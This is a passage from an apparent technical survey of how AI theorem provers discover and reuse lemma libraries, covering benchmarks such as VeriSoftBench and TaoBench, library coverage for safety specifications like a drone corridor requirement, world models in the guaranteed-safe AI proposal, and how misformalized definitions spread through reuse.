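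LemmaNet first has the model read the program and state the property in simple terms, with its own proof. The model then compares this version with the official condition and proposes lemmas to connect the two. One such lemma states that if address p comes no later than address q in the same memory block, it also comes no later than q + k for any k ≥ 0. During the proof, the agent can adjust lemmas that don't quite fit. The final proof is always of the official condition, so misreading the program can waste time but cannot make Rocq accept a false result.

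LemmaNet proved 364 of 941 conditions, while AutoRocq, the agent it extends, proved 287. Preparing the lemmas cost an average of 12 to 17 cents per condition, compared with 36 cents to $1.03 for the proof itself. LemmaNet was the only tested tool to prove 78 of the conditions, and 69 of those proofs used at least one discovered lemma. Lemmas were most likely to matter in those cases, however, and 212 of all 364 proofs used one.

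Extra lemmas also did some harm, as they did with `grind`. AutoRocq proved 25 conditions that LemmaNet missed. In 12 of these, the new lemmas clashed with existing definitions and failed to load. In seven, the agent used too many steps adapting lemmas when a suitable one was already available.

Zhao and colleagues designed LemmaNet to finish individual proofs, and they instruct the model that lemmas can be very specific to the goal. They report how many proofs used a lemma, but these counts don't show whether a lemma written for one condition ever helped with another. Some probably could, since the lemma about addresses and another example, that an unsigned 16-bit number is never negative, apply to any C program. About 30 percent of the lemmas used in the proofs were about memory. Storing the general lemmas might save the model from rediscovering the same facts, but that would have to be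 tested.

### What makes a lemma reusable

The LEGO-Prover lemma that x + 1/(2x) ≥ √2 is a special case of the inequality u + v ≥ 2√(uv), which holds for any nonnegative u and v. Setting u = x and v = 1/(2x) gives the lemma. The general inequality applies to many more problems than the special case, which is of little use outside the problem it came from.

LEGO-Prover's evolver asked a model to generalise lemmas thousands of times, but this was not enough. It usually started from one existing lemma, and the library kept the result whether or not any proof used it. DreamProver looks for what several theorems have in common before it writes a lemma, and it drops lemmas that are rarely used. Removing the repeated rounds reduced the number of solved inequalities by 28, and removing clustering reduced it by another 23, which suggests that both steps matter.

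A prover also has to find the relevant lemma. DreamProver makes this easier by keeping its libraries small, but that may not be enough for the weakest provers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that small models with limited room in their prompts may struggle, especially when the problem's field isn't known in advance and the prompt has to include several libraries. Such models would again depend on premise selection.

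Some reusable lemmas duplicate what Mathlib already has. DreamProver's number-theory collection, for example, includes the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Part of the benefit of such a collection may therefore come from giving the model a few relevant facts in a convenient form, as a good search tool would. *MathlibLemma* (2026) instead has models look for "folklore" lemmas, facts that mathematicians use without comment but that Mathlib lacks. These lemmas would fill a gap in Mathlib, but their usefulness will only become clear if later proofs use them.

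Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that models' main weakness is producing general theorems, and that the same systems would do better with libraries written by people. They propose a test in which researchers start from a known library, construct problems that share its lemmas, and check whether a system finds and reuses them.

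## Competition problems and repository tasks as tests of library use

The test that Berlot-Attwell and colleagues propose would fill a gap, because most published scores for provers are poor evidence that a prover can use a library it has not seen before. To use a new library, a prover must find the right item, understand unfamiliar definitions, and combine several items into a proof. Suppose a banking project defines a ledger as a list of transfers and has a lemma that no single transfer changes the total balance. To prove that a whole ledger leaves the total unchanged, a prover must find the lemma, see from the definition that a ledger is a list, and set up an induction that applies the lemma once per transfer. A prover that lacks one of these skills fails, and the score doesn't show which one was missing.

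### Competition sets

The problems in miniF2F and the 672 in PutnamBench are short, self-contained statements. They use concepts such as primes and integrals, which Mathlib already defines and which appear many times in models' training data. PutnamBench takes its problems from the Putnam Competition, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada with a median score that is typically zero.

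In about two years, provers went from solving almost none of PutnamBench to solving all of it. In July 2024, George Tsoukalas, one of its creators, wrote in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive that the methods his team tried had solved one of 640 Lean problems. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the company's system of the same name had solved 668 of 672 by January 2026. The company announced solutions to the last four in August, after correcting faulty statements in 28 problems. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists five systems with a perfect score. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* that the reported scores of recent systems on miniF2F have also reached 100 percent.

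The price is falling too. Aleph spent an average of $74 per problem. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) reports solving all 672 problems with Claude Opus 5 for an average of $4.72 each.

These problems test whether a prover can combine facts. Aleph's proofs averaged 924 lines and about 18 theorems or lemmas, but Aleph had to formulate and prove these itself. A perfect score therefore shows that a prover can derive what it needs from Mathlib, not that it can learn to use an unfamiliar library written by someone else.

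### VeriSoftBench

*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 proof tasks from 23 open-source Lean projects, which verify compilers, type systems, cryptographic circuits and similar software. Every task uses at least one definition that exists only in its project. The benchmark excludes theorems that a standard tactic such as `grind` could prove by itself.

The average task refers directly to 11.6 items from other files in its project. Its dependency closure, which adds everything those items rely on, contains 37.9 items. PutnamBench problems don't depend on any project, and they use an average of only 3.3 library items. The difference in library items is less informative, because PutnamBench includes no proofs and its count therefore covers only the items mentioned in its problem statements.

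Each model attempted the tasks in two settings. In one, the prompt contained every definition and lemma statement in the project, or as many as would fit. In the other, it contained only the items used in the developers' proof and the definitions needed to understand them. In both settings, Xin and colleagues removed the proofs and left out any lemmas in the theorem's own file.

The general models had eight attempts at each task and could correct each attempt up to three times using Lean's error messages. Goedel-Prover-V2, the model trained for Lean proofs, also had eight attempts but without these corrections, because Xin and colleagues treated it as a complete system with its own feedback loop.

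| Model | Whole project | Relevant items only | Extra tasks proved | Factor by which the odds rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.8% | 41.0% | 31 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.2% | 31.2% | 40 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.8% | 12.6% | 9 | 1.2 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 5.2% | 5.6% | 2 | 1.1 |

Gemini failed 59 percent of the tasks even when it was given the relevant items, so finding them was not its main difficulty. Irrelevant material did more harm in big projects. In the two largest, Gemini's success rate was 17.6 percent with the relevant items and 10.9 percent with as much of the project as would fit. In the other 21, the rates were 47.6 and 43.7 percent.

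Success also fell as dependency chains got longer. A chain's length is the number of layers of definitions and lemmas beneath a theorem, each built on the one below. About half of the tasks have chains of five or more layers.

| Longest chain | Gemini 3 Pro, whole project | Gemini 3 Pro, relevant items only |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 32.6% | 38.0% |
| 4–6 | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| 7 or more | 15.6% | 21.1% |

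All of these rates are below Gemini's overall scores, which should be impossible if the three groups cover the whole benchmark, so only the trend is reliable. Chain length predicted failure better than the length of the developers' proof or the number of items the theorem used directly. Some of the link between chain length and failure reflects differences between projects. When Xin and colleagues removed these, the correlation between chain length and success weakened from about −0.36 to −0.21.

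### Why the weakest prover gained least

Goedel-Prover-V2 proved just two more tasks when given only the relevant items. A prover that starts at 5 percent has less to gain in percentage points, but that explains only part of the small gain. If its odds of success had risen by the same factor as Claude's, it would have proved about 12 more. These counts are small and noisy, so the exact size of the shortfall means little.

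The design of the experiment probably explains more. The whole-project prompt always contained the relevant items too, because Xin and colleagues put them in first when a project was too large to fit. Both settings therefore supplied the lemmas from other files, and the comparison measures the benefit of removing irrelevant items. Removing them won't help a prover that can't use the lemmas it is given.

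Gemini's errors are consistent with this. In about 49 percent of its failed tasks, the first error was a name that Lean didn't recognise, and the proportion was almost the same in both settings. Xin and colleagues interpret these errors as references to definitions and lemmas that don't exist, though a mistyped variable can produce the same message. If the length of the list had been the main cause, unrecognised names should have been less common with the short list.

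Xin and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar abstractions, long dependency chains, training on competition mathematics and the limit of eight attempts may all have contributed to Goedel-Prover-V2's poor results, but they did not isolate the cause.

Xin and colleagues withheld lemmas in a smaller comparison. Harmonic's Aristotle prover needs a project that compiles, so for 100 tasks they left in the lemmas that come before the theorem in its own file. Aristotle proved 69 of these tasks and Gemini proved 65. Without the same-file lemmas, Gemini proved 41. The lemmas multiplied Gemini's odds of success by 2.7, compared with 1.3 for removing clutter and 1.7 to 1.8 for the experts' lemmas in VeruSAGE-Bench. Lemmas that developers wrote for a closely related purpose can help a lot, but Xin and colleagues tested only Gemini both with and without them, so the comparison doesn't show whether a weaker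 prover would gain as much.

### The same theorems with different definitions

*TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether provers can work with definitions other than Mathlib's. It took 150 exercises from Terence Tao's Lean companion to his textbook *Analysis I*, which builds many basic concepts from scratch. Each exercise has an equivalent version that uses Mathlib's definitions. GPT-5.1 wrote these versions, and people who knew both the mathematics and Lean checked them and corrected 33. The prompt for Tao's version included all the definitions needed to state the problem.

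| Model | Attempts | Mathlib's definitions | Tao's definitions | Factor by which the odds fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 72.7% | 49.3% | 2.7 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 70.7% | 37.3% | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 69.3% | 41.3% | 3.2 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 50.0% | 22.0% | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 70.0% | 47.3% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 64.7% | 52.0% | 1.7 |
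| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 60.7% | 46.0% | 1.8 |

The first four models are specialised Lean provers. The specialised provers lost 26 percentage points on average, a figure that includes a run of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 without step-by-step reasoning. On Tao's versions, the three general models beat all the small specialised provers with a sixteenth as many attempts.

The gap widened as exercises needed more local definitions. On exercises that needed none, the specialised provers solved 67 percent of Tao's versions and 68 percent of the Mathlib versions. On exercises that needed ten or more, they solved 6 percent of Tao's versions and 53 percent of the Mathlib versions.

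Taylor and colleagues conclude that the provers generalise poorly to new definitions, but one of their examples suggests that this is only part of the explanation. The exercise is to prove that if a property holds at n, and holds at m whenever it holds at m + 1, then it holds at every number up to n. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B succeeded in 64 of 128 attempts with Mathlib's natural numbers and in none with Tao's. Tao defines his own natural numbers, addition and order, so neither Mathlib's lemmas about order nor tactics such as `omega` apply to them. The prover has to prove basic facts first, which would be extra work even for someone who fully understood the definitions.

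The 26-point drop therefore reflects both unfamiliar definitions and the loss of Mathlib's theorems about the familiar ones. This matters for premise 3 because a library that defines the concepts in a new specification but proves little about them may help a weaker prover very little.

Mathlib's definitions are not always easier to work with. Mathlib expresses limits through filters, a very general notion of closeness, while Tao uses the explicit definition found in most textbooks. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved the squeeze theorem for limits in two of 128 attempts with Tao's definition and in none with Mathlib's, although two successes are very weak evidence of a difference.

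Taylor and colleagues also removed the local definitions from the prompt for Tao's exercises. The number of exercises solved fell from 74 to 46 for Goedel-Prover-V2-32B but only from 33 to 30 for Kimina-Prover-8B. The prover with the lowest score again benefited least from the definitions. Models could solve some exercises without them because many of Tao's concepts are identical or similar to Mathlib's.

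### Citing lemmas that do not exist

Even with Mathlib, models make many mistakes when they have to cite it from memory. In *FATE*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) tested that year's models on two problem sets. FATE-H contains the algebra problems used in the search experiments, and FATE-X contains 100 problems at or above the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Each model wrote 64 complete proofs per problem without running Lean or looking anything up. The best models solved 3 percent of FATE-H, and no model solved any problem in FATE-X.

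DeepSeek-R1 works out a proof in ordinary language before it writes any Lean. On FATE-H, experts judged that reasoning correct for 71 of the 100 problems, but none of the model's formal proofs passed.

Experts then examined the formal proofs that followed correct reasoning. They found what Jiang and colleagues call "Mathlib hallucinations" in 70 of 71 proofs from DeepSeek-R1 and 35 of 39 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The term covers lemmas that don't exist and real lemmas cited under the wrong name or in the wrong form. Mistakes with Lean's syntax, types and conventions were about as common, appearing in 70 of 71 and 36 of 39. Correct citations alone could therefore have fixed at most one of DeepSeek-R1's proofs and three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's.

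Some of the missing lemmas may have existed in earlier versions of Mathlib. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Refactor*, point out that Mathlib changes almost every week and often renames items, while a model's knowledge stops when its training data ends. A prover that can search the current files and run Lean can correct outdated references. Sonnet 5 did far better on FATE-H in Claude Code, even without a dedicated search tool, though it is also a much newer model.

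Searching the library is less useful when it lacks the definitions a problem needs. In FATE-X, 38 problems need definitions that Mathlib lacked, so a prover has to develop some theory about those definitions before it can solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1's attempts and found that it rarely wrote general lemmas about the concepts involved, and never about the newly defined properties.

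The strongest models can now do this on a large scale. Lean's newer benchmark, lean-eval, contains hard problems that take mostly existing Mathlib definitions and perhaps a page of setup to state. Lwin reports that GPT-6 Astra, with strategic guidance from a person, completed one of the benchmark's software-verification tasks in 28,600 lines of Lean across 233 files. The model had to prove, among other things, that every computation in the calculus of constructions, a formal language, eventually stops.

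### What a high competition score predicts

A high competition score predicts very little about how well a small specialised prover will use a new library. Jiang and colleagues count Goedel-Prover-V2 among the provers that approach 100 percent on miniF2F, yet it proved about one in 18 VeriSoftBench tasks when its prompt contained all the relevant items. Its competition score depended on knowledge of Mathlib that it could not apply to other projects.

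General models have improved at both kinds of task. Lwin ran several coding agents on the 100 VeriSoftBench tasks that include same-file lemmas. They could read the project's files, from which he had removed the proofs:

| Agent and model | Tasks proved | Tasks proved under a stricter rule | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 at high effort | 100 | 89 | $135 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 at low effort | 96 | 89 | $157 |
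| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort | 93 | 82 | $69 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort | 67 | 61 | $45 |

The same model proved 26 more tasks with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, than with OpenCode, so a score depends heavily on the program that lets the model search and edit files. Lwin's framework raised the Codex result to 100 but the OpenCode result only to 70. The stricter rule excludes proofs that depend on axioms outside Lean's standard three, including proofs that rely on a project lemma with an unproved placeholder.

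These near-perfect scores warrant caution. Lwin works for Astrio Labs, which developed the framework he was testing. The 100 tasks are easier than the full benchmark, which he did not run. The projects are also public, so the newer models' training data may include the original proofs.

Tasks built from newly generated programs reduce that last problem. Ganguly and colleagues had models write Rust solutions to public programming problems, translated the programs into Lean, and generated specifications for them. The translations contain unfamiliar loop structures. They also use fixed-size integers, so a proof often has to show that no calculation overflows.

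EasyProver, using Claude Fable 5 without further training, solved 669 of the 672 PutnamBench problems. It proved 52.7 percent of a sample of 2,000 of the new specifications, with a limit of 30 minutes each. This score may understate its ability, because the generator deliberately writes some false specifications. Even so, a system that solves nearly all of PutnamBench can still fail on many proofs about ordinary programs.

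None of these newer tests used a small model, so they don't show whether weaker provers have learned to use unfamiliar libraries. But they raise the question of how often anyone will need a weaker prover. With Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 74 cents for each VeriSoftBench task it proved, so a cheaper model could save only tens of cents per proof.

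## Whether existing libraries cover new safety specifications and world models

Every task in those benchmarks came with its definitions already written, because a developer had to state each theorem before anyone could remove its proof. A new safety specification may need concepts that no library contains. The benchmarks therefore provide little evidence for or against premise 3, that new tasks stay within the library's coverage.

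One way to check whether a library covers a specification is to list the concepts the specification needs and mark each as defined with supporting lemmas, defined only, or absent. "Defined only" is a separate category because a bare definition may help a prover very little, as with Tao's own definition of the natural numbers.

### A drone in its corridor

As an invented example, suppose a delivery drone has to stay in a corridor 20 metres wide. Under a stated wind model, the probability that it leaves within ten minutes must be below one in a million. If Y(t) is the drone's distance in metres from the centreline after t seconds, the requirement is

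P(|Y(t)| > 10 for some t from 0 to 600) < 10⁻⁶.

Y depends on a lot of theory, even though the formula is short. Differential equations relate the forces on the drone to its motion. The wind is a stochastic process, a quantity that varies randomly over time. The phrase "for some t" makes this a question of reachability, that is, whether a system can ever enter a given state. The drone's computer also steers using floating-point arithmetic, which rounds most results.

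| Concept | Mark | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Defined with lemmas | Mathlib |
| Differential equations | Defined with basic lemmas | Mathlib, and further developed in Isabelle |
| Random motion in continuous time | Defined, with lemmas still growing | Mathlib and a separate Lean project |
| Reachability | Defined with lemmas, for step-by-step systems | CSLib |
| Floating-point code | Defined with lemmas, but in Rocq | Flocq |
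| This drone in this wind | Absent | Somebody has to write it |

These marks are rough and can change with new releases. For differential equations, Mathlib has the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, which gives conditions for an equation to have exactly one solution. Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs also has verified programs that compute bounds on solutions, which is closer to what an engineer needs.

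Models of gusts often start from Brownian motion, a random path whose successive changes are independent and normally distributed. Kurgan and colleagues list a separate Lean project on Brownian motion with 1,071 declarations. They describe Lean's coverage as strongest in foundations and standard university mathematics, and the mathematics needed to model the drone's wind is near the edge of those areas.

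The phrase "for some t" calls for supporting lemmas because ten minutes contain uncountably many moments, and the rules of probability only cover countable combinations of events. If the drone's path is continuous, checking the rational values of t is enough, but that needs a proof. StatsMLlib, a Lean library for probability and statistics, lists "separable suprema", which deal with this kind of difficulty.

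CSLib's notion of reachability is general but doesn't fit the drone well. Henson and Montesi provide multistep transitions and reachable states for every labelled transition system, but each step is only possible or impossible. Somebody would have to add probabilities and durations to model the drone.

An engineer can avoid most of the list by choosing a simpler model. Suppose its only assumptions are that the drone's sideways error at any moment is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, and that its sideways speed never exceeds one metre a second. The drone's sideways position is then always within half a metre of its position at the nearest whole second, so it can leave the corridor only if it is at least 9.5 metres off centre at one of 601 whole seconds. An error that large is 6.3 standard deviations and has a probability of about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ at each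 of those seconds. The probability of leaving the corridor is at most the sum of these 601 probabilities, which is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, or one in seven million.

This proof needs some probability theory but no differential equations, Brownian motion or transition systems, so a fairly weak prover might manage it. But somebody still has to justify the figure of 1.5 metres, either by deriving it from the physics of flight or by measuring it. Whether a library covers a specification therefore depends partly on what people choose to assume, and they may keep a specification within the library by assuming the part that was hard to prove.

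### Libraries beyond pure mathematics

Lean's libraries for other subjects are mostly young. According to *About* by Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, CSLib was announced in August 2025, and StatLib (mathematical statistics) and EconLib (economic theory) launched in June 2026. CSLib (2026) announced its official launch on 20 February. The project formalizes computer science concepts and builds tools for reasoning about real-world code.

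Physlib, a community library for physics, is older and larger. It combines a library that began in high-energy physics with one for quantum information, and its maintainers say the two halves barely overlap so far. Both began far from the physics needed to model a system such as a drone in a crosswind.

| Library | Subject | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | Mathematics | 351,397 declarations |
| Physlib | Physics | 8,205 declarations |
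| CSLib | Computer science | 2,273 declarations |
| StatsMLlib | Probability, statistics and learning theory | 90 modules |

Physlib has about 2 percent as many declarations as Mathlib, and CSLib has less than 1 percent, based on counts from Kurgan and colleagues. StatLib is also at an early stage. Reservoir (2026), Lean's package registry, lists 17 releases of it between July and 22 November 2026, all numbered 0.1.0.

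Some of these projects overlap. StatLib and StatsMLlib both cover statistics, and Lean Machine Learning's *Roadmap* describes plans for another library for machine-learning theory, with tools for connecting formal specifications of random algorithms to executable programs. The PhysLib that Li and colleagues tested is separate from the other physics library, which has almost the same name. In November 2025, a participant in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive could name only a handful of examples of work with physical units in Lean. If two libraries define a unit or a random process differently, a specification that uses both needs a proof that the definitions agree.

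Some parts of a library can also be checked more carefully than others. Physlib's maintainers review its main part carefully but give PhyslibAlpha, a section for large or AI-generated contributions, only a light "one-look" review. They also don't promise to repair this section when it breaks. A safety proof that relies on it would need a review of its own.

The best-developed tools for the drone's control system are outside Lean. KeYmaera X is a prover for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, such as those of a controller that adjusts the rotors a hundred times a second. It can prove that a system stays within limits without solving its differential equations. Suppose a distance x shrinks at a rate equal to itself, so x′ = −x. Then x² changes at the rate −2x², which is never positive, so if x² starts at or below 1, it stays there.

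KeYmaera X suits a drone flying in wind that can vary arbitrarily within fixed bounds, but it is less suited to the one-in-a-million requirement, which depends on probabilities. A full proof might therefore need KeYmaera X for the control system, Lean for the probabilities and Rocq for the floating-point code. No single kernel would check all three parts, and the proof would be most vulnerable to error where a person restates one system's result as an assumption in another.

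### World-model modules in the guaranteed-safe proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1. Probabilistic models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited are at level 3. Level 4 also requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the basic laws of physics.

A sound abstraction can leave out detail, but it must include every possible outcome. Suppose a coarse drone model records only which one-metre strip of the corridor the drone is in. It is sound if it allows every move between strips that the detailed model allows. A proof that the drone can't leave the corridor in the coarse model then applies to the detailed model too. The coarse model may also allow moves that no real drone could make, so a proof can fail even though the drone is safe.

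Experts could turn an approximate model into a reusable module by proving once that it is sound. Later provers would then work with this simpler model. Mathematical libraries divide the work in the same way, and such a module could help a weaker prover for the same reason.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using rigorous models for sensors and weaker ones for social behaviour within the same system. They doubt that anyone can model people both accurately and intelligibly, so they propose listing things a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe whichever of them the person does. CSLib's transition systems already suit models of this kind, because a state can have several possible next states.

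Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. For more complex environments, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write probabilistic programs for experts to audit. They also describe a hierarchy of verified hardware that starts with sensors, memory and processors, so that the proof for a larger machine can rely on the proofs for its parts.

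Dalrymple has pursued the proposal as director of the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme set out to build a common language and platform for maintaining world models and specifications and checking proof certificates. Such a platform would make modules easier to share, but somebody would still have to write and audit each one.

In the 2024 paper, the modules are only outlines. The world model for a medical diagnosis system, for example, is a single sentence calling for models of the human body and of environmental factors. The available parts are mainly general ones, such as probability, transition systems and some physics.

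### Do specifications keep using the same concepts?

Existing libraries may provide enough coverage because new specifications reuse a small set of concepts. Requirements to stay in a region, avoid a collision or return the original data use distances, sets, probabilities and program states, whatever the product. Dalrymple and colleagues note that control engineers routinely write such specifications, including for drones.

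The dependency counts of Kurgan and colleagues partly support this. In the 24 Lean projects they studied besides Mathlib, about 87 percent of all dependencies are on another project, usually Mathlib, so new work relies heavily on existing libraries. But Lean inserts many of these references automatically, and most of the projects are pure mathematics, where authors choose topics that Mathlib can support.

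Against this, each deployment brings concepts of its own. The compression theorem for zlib is a real specification that someone has proved, and the others below are proposals by Dalrymple and colleagues:

| Specification | Concepts that libraries can supply | Concepts that need new work |
|---|---|---|
| Decompressing returns the original data | Bytes, functions | The compression format |
| A car follows a ranked set of driving rules | Orderings, distances, time | Lawful driving, how other road users behave |
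| A DNA synthesiser rejects dangerous orders | Sequences, probability | Which sequences could help to make a pathogen |
| A chatbot never gives harmful advice | Very little | Advice, harm and their consequences |

The middle two need new facts about the world more than new mathematics. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest making such specifications easier by writing them for the whole system. Nobody has formally defined what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but the distance between a car and a person is easy to define, so the requirement can be about distance alone. The difficulty remains, because the world model still has to describe how often the camera misses someone.

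Formal definitions of harm exist, but people disagree about whether some actions harm anyone. Proofs can sometimes resolve differences between definitions. In work published in 2018, Parsert formalized two standard models of an economy in Isabelle. The economics literature defined various components in different ways, so Parsert proved which definitions were equivalent and which implied others. That works when the definitions express the same idea in different ways, but if an action counts as harmful under one definition and not under another, no lemma can reconcile them.

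Developers could replace harm with something measurable, such as the number of injuries. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a substitute may match people's judgement in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system optimises for it. They also describe specifications in which a neural network decides whether something counts as harm. Such a concept counts as "defined only" in the coverage test, because a prover can use the word in a statement but has no lemmas about it. A library of ordinary mathematics won't provide any.

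Missing concepts would matter less if they were easy to add. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) presents a Lean library for research on economics and computation in which a language model writes the Lean code and people check that the formal statements match the original papers. The project, since renamed AppliedModelingLib and widened to other applied mathematics, is meant to let researchers formalize their work without knowing Lean. This could quickly extend coverage in fields that already have precise written definitions, but harm has no such definition.

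Even when a library has good coverage, a model may not be able to write the specification. Kurgan and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 plain descriptions of 24 theorems that were new to Mathlib and asked it to state them in Lean, without proofs. Lean accepted 22 of the statements, but only five had the intended meaning. With related items from the previous version of Mathlib supplied, the number rose to eight. About ten failed under all conditions, apparently in part because the descriptions were too vague to determine the exact statement. The sample is small, but the same problem could affect safety requirements, which often begin as vague descriptions.

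Premise 3 therefore looks reasonable for software that only transforms data. It is plausible for machines in a narrow setting if somebody writes the missing model, and weak for general-purpose assistants.

### A consistent model of the wrong wind

A world-model module in a proof assistant can state its assumptions, such as facts about the wind, as axioms, or it can construct a mathematical object and prove that it has the required properties. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* recommends caution with axioms, since contradictory or false ones undermine every proof that uses them. Constructing the object rules out a contradiction, but it doesn't make the model accurate.

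The simple drone model, for example, assumes that the sideways error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres and that the sideways speed is at most one metre a second. These assumptions are consistent, because a drone would satisfy both if it started at a distance from the centreline drawn from that distribution and kept exactly that distance for ten minutes, although no real drone flies like that.

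Suppose another company reuses the module in a windier valley, where the standard deviation is two metres, half a metre more than the module assumes. The kernel still accepts the old proof, because the theorem is still true of the drones it describes. But with the correct figure, the same calculation gives an upper limit of one in 800 instead of one in seven million, so the original guarantee is useless in the new valley.

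A few hundred flights would show whether 1.5 metres is about right, but the proof depends on how often the drone is at least 9.5 metres off centre. Under the model, that happens in about one measurement in four billion, or once in 130 years of readings taken every second. No practical test could confirm that the normal distribution holds so far out. Testing the requirement directly is also impractical, because it would take about three million flights without a departure to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million.

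Anyone who reuses a module can keep its theorems but must recheck its assumptions. The numbers and the conditions behind them may have changed, for example if the drone carries a heavier load. The module may also leave out something that didn't matter before, such as the downdraught from other drones. Better physics would not remove the need for these checks. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect physical theory couldn't show whether a molecule is toxic to people without further facts about human cells.

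Modules that are each accurate can still be wrong when combined. If each of two position sensors fails on one flight in 10,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in 100 million. If the same radio interference disables both, they could fail together on one flight in 10,000. Nobody could learn this from either sensor's model alone, so whoever combines the models has to check whether the failures are independent.

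In the break-even formula, all this checking counts toward c₁, the cost of a proof with the library. A cheaper prover doesn't reduce the cost of the checking, because most of that work is measurement.

Some checks can continue while the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring for signs that the world model is inaccurate and, when they appear, handing control to a trustworthy backup instead of switching the system off, because switching off a moving vehicle may be dangerous. The drone can easily monitor its own sideways speed, but it can't tell from one flight whether rare errors follow a normal distribution.

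A world model can also become inaccurate because of the system it was meant to make safe. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who get used to autonomous cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. A traffic model based on measurements from before the cars arrived would be out of date, even though every proof in the library would still pass the proof checker.

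## Wrong definitions and how they spread through reuse

A library can also be wrong because a definition doesn't mean what its author intended. Theorems that use the definition can then be true but useless. Researchers call this kind of mistake, in a definition or a statement, a misformalization.

The kernel can't detect a misformalization, because the intended meaning is only in the author's head or in a comment that the kernel ignores.

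### A clearance that is never negative

Suppose a robotics library measures in centimetres how much room a robot has:

```lean
def clearance (distance radius : ℕ) : ℕ := distance - radius

def Safe (distance : ℕ → ℕ) (radius : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ t, 0 ≤ clearance (distance t) radius

theorem safe_if_clear_at_start (distance : ℕ → ℕ) (radius : ℕ)
    (h : radius ≤ distance 0) : Safe distance radius :=
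  fun _ => Nat.zero_le _
```

Here `distance t` is the distance from the robot's centre to the nearest person at time t. A robot is safe if its clearance never drops below zero, and the theorem appears to guarantee this for any robot that starts clear of people.

But the natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean's subtraction on them stops at zero. If a robot with a radius of 40 centimetres has its centre 30 centimetres from somebody, it has hit them. Its clearance should be −10, but Lean computes 0. Every robot therefore counts as safe, even one that drives into people. The proof uses only the fact that no natural number is below zero and does not use the hypothesis `h`.

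Neither definition looks wrong by itself, so a reviewer has to read the two together to see the mistake. If `Safe` required the clearance to be strictly positive, the robot in the example would fail the test, as it should. Switching `clearance` to integers would also fix the problem.

Suppose a second team proves that its scheduler keeps 50 of these robots safe, and a third team cites that theorem in a proof about a whole warehouse. Both proofs may be long and correct, but their conclusions about safety would be true of any robots. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for reviewing Lean statements, distinguishes two ways a theorem can depend on something. If something used only in the proof changes, the proof can break, but the theorem still means the same thing. A change to a definition used in the statement, or to any definition beneath it, can alter what the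 theorem means without altering its text. Wrong definitions spread through this second kind of dependency, which also accounts for most of the reuse in Mathlib.

The faulty library would also appear to help weaker provers a great deal, since even the cheapest model could use it to prove any robot safe in one line. Premise 2 would then seem to hold, but only because premise 4 had failed.

### Six types of misformalization

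*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's collection of 7,559 Lean statements, many of them open problems. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations in it, which fall into six types:

| Where the fault starts | Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | The formalizer leaves out a hypothesis |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 | The formalizer forgets that Lean's natural numbers include 0 |
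| Translation | Syntactic | 9 | A bracket is in the wrong place |
| Vague source | Implicit convention | 23 | The source means "for large enough N" but omits it |
| Wrong source | Reporting | 15 | A later paper turns "at most" into "exactly" |
| Wrong source | Mathematical | 1 | The original problem contains an error |

Translation accounts for 87 percent of the cases, some of which involved faulty definitions. One contributor defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by requiring every coefficient to be odd, including those above the polynomial's degree. The coefficients of x + 1, for example, are 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on. Zero is even, so no polynomial meets this definition, and any statement about all polynomials with odd coefficients would be vacuously true.

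Another definition, of groups of polynomial growth, required the number of elements within n steps of the identity to be at most C·nᵈ for every n, including zero. At n = 0 there is one element, the identity, but the bound is zero unless d is zero. Only finite groups can meet the bound with d = 0, so the definition excluded all infinite groups, which are the interesting cases.

A sound definition can also mislead the people who reuse it. One formalizer used Mathlib's `Partition` to divide a group into subgroups, but for subgroups `Partition` requires only that they generate the group, not that they cover it. *Fyan* (2026) gives a similar case. `Ideal` in Mathlib means a left ideal, which need only be closed under multiplication from the left. A statement that used it for a textbook's "ideal" passed review, although the record already contained evidence of the difference.

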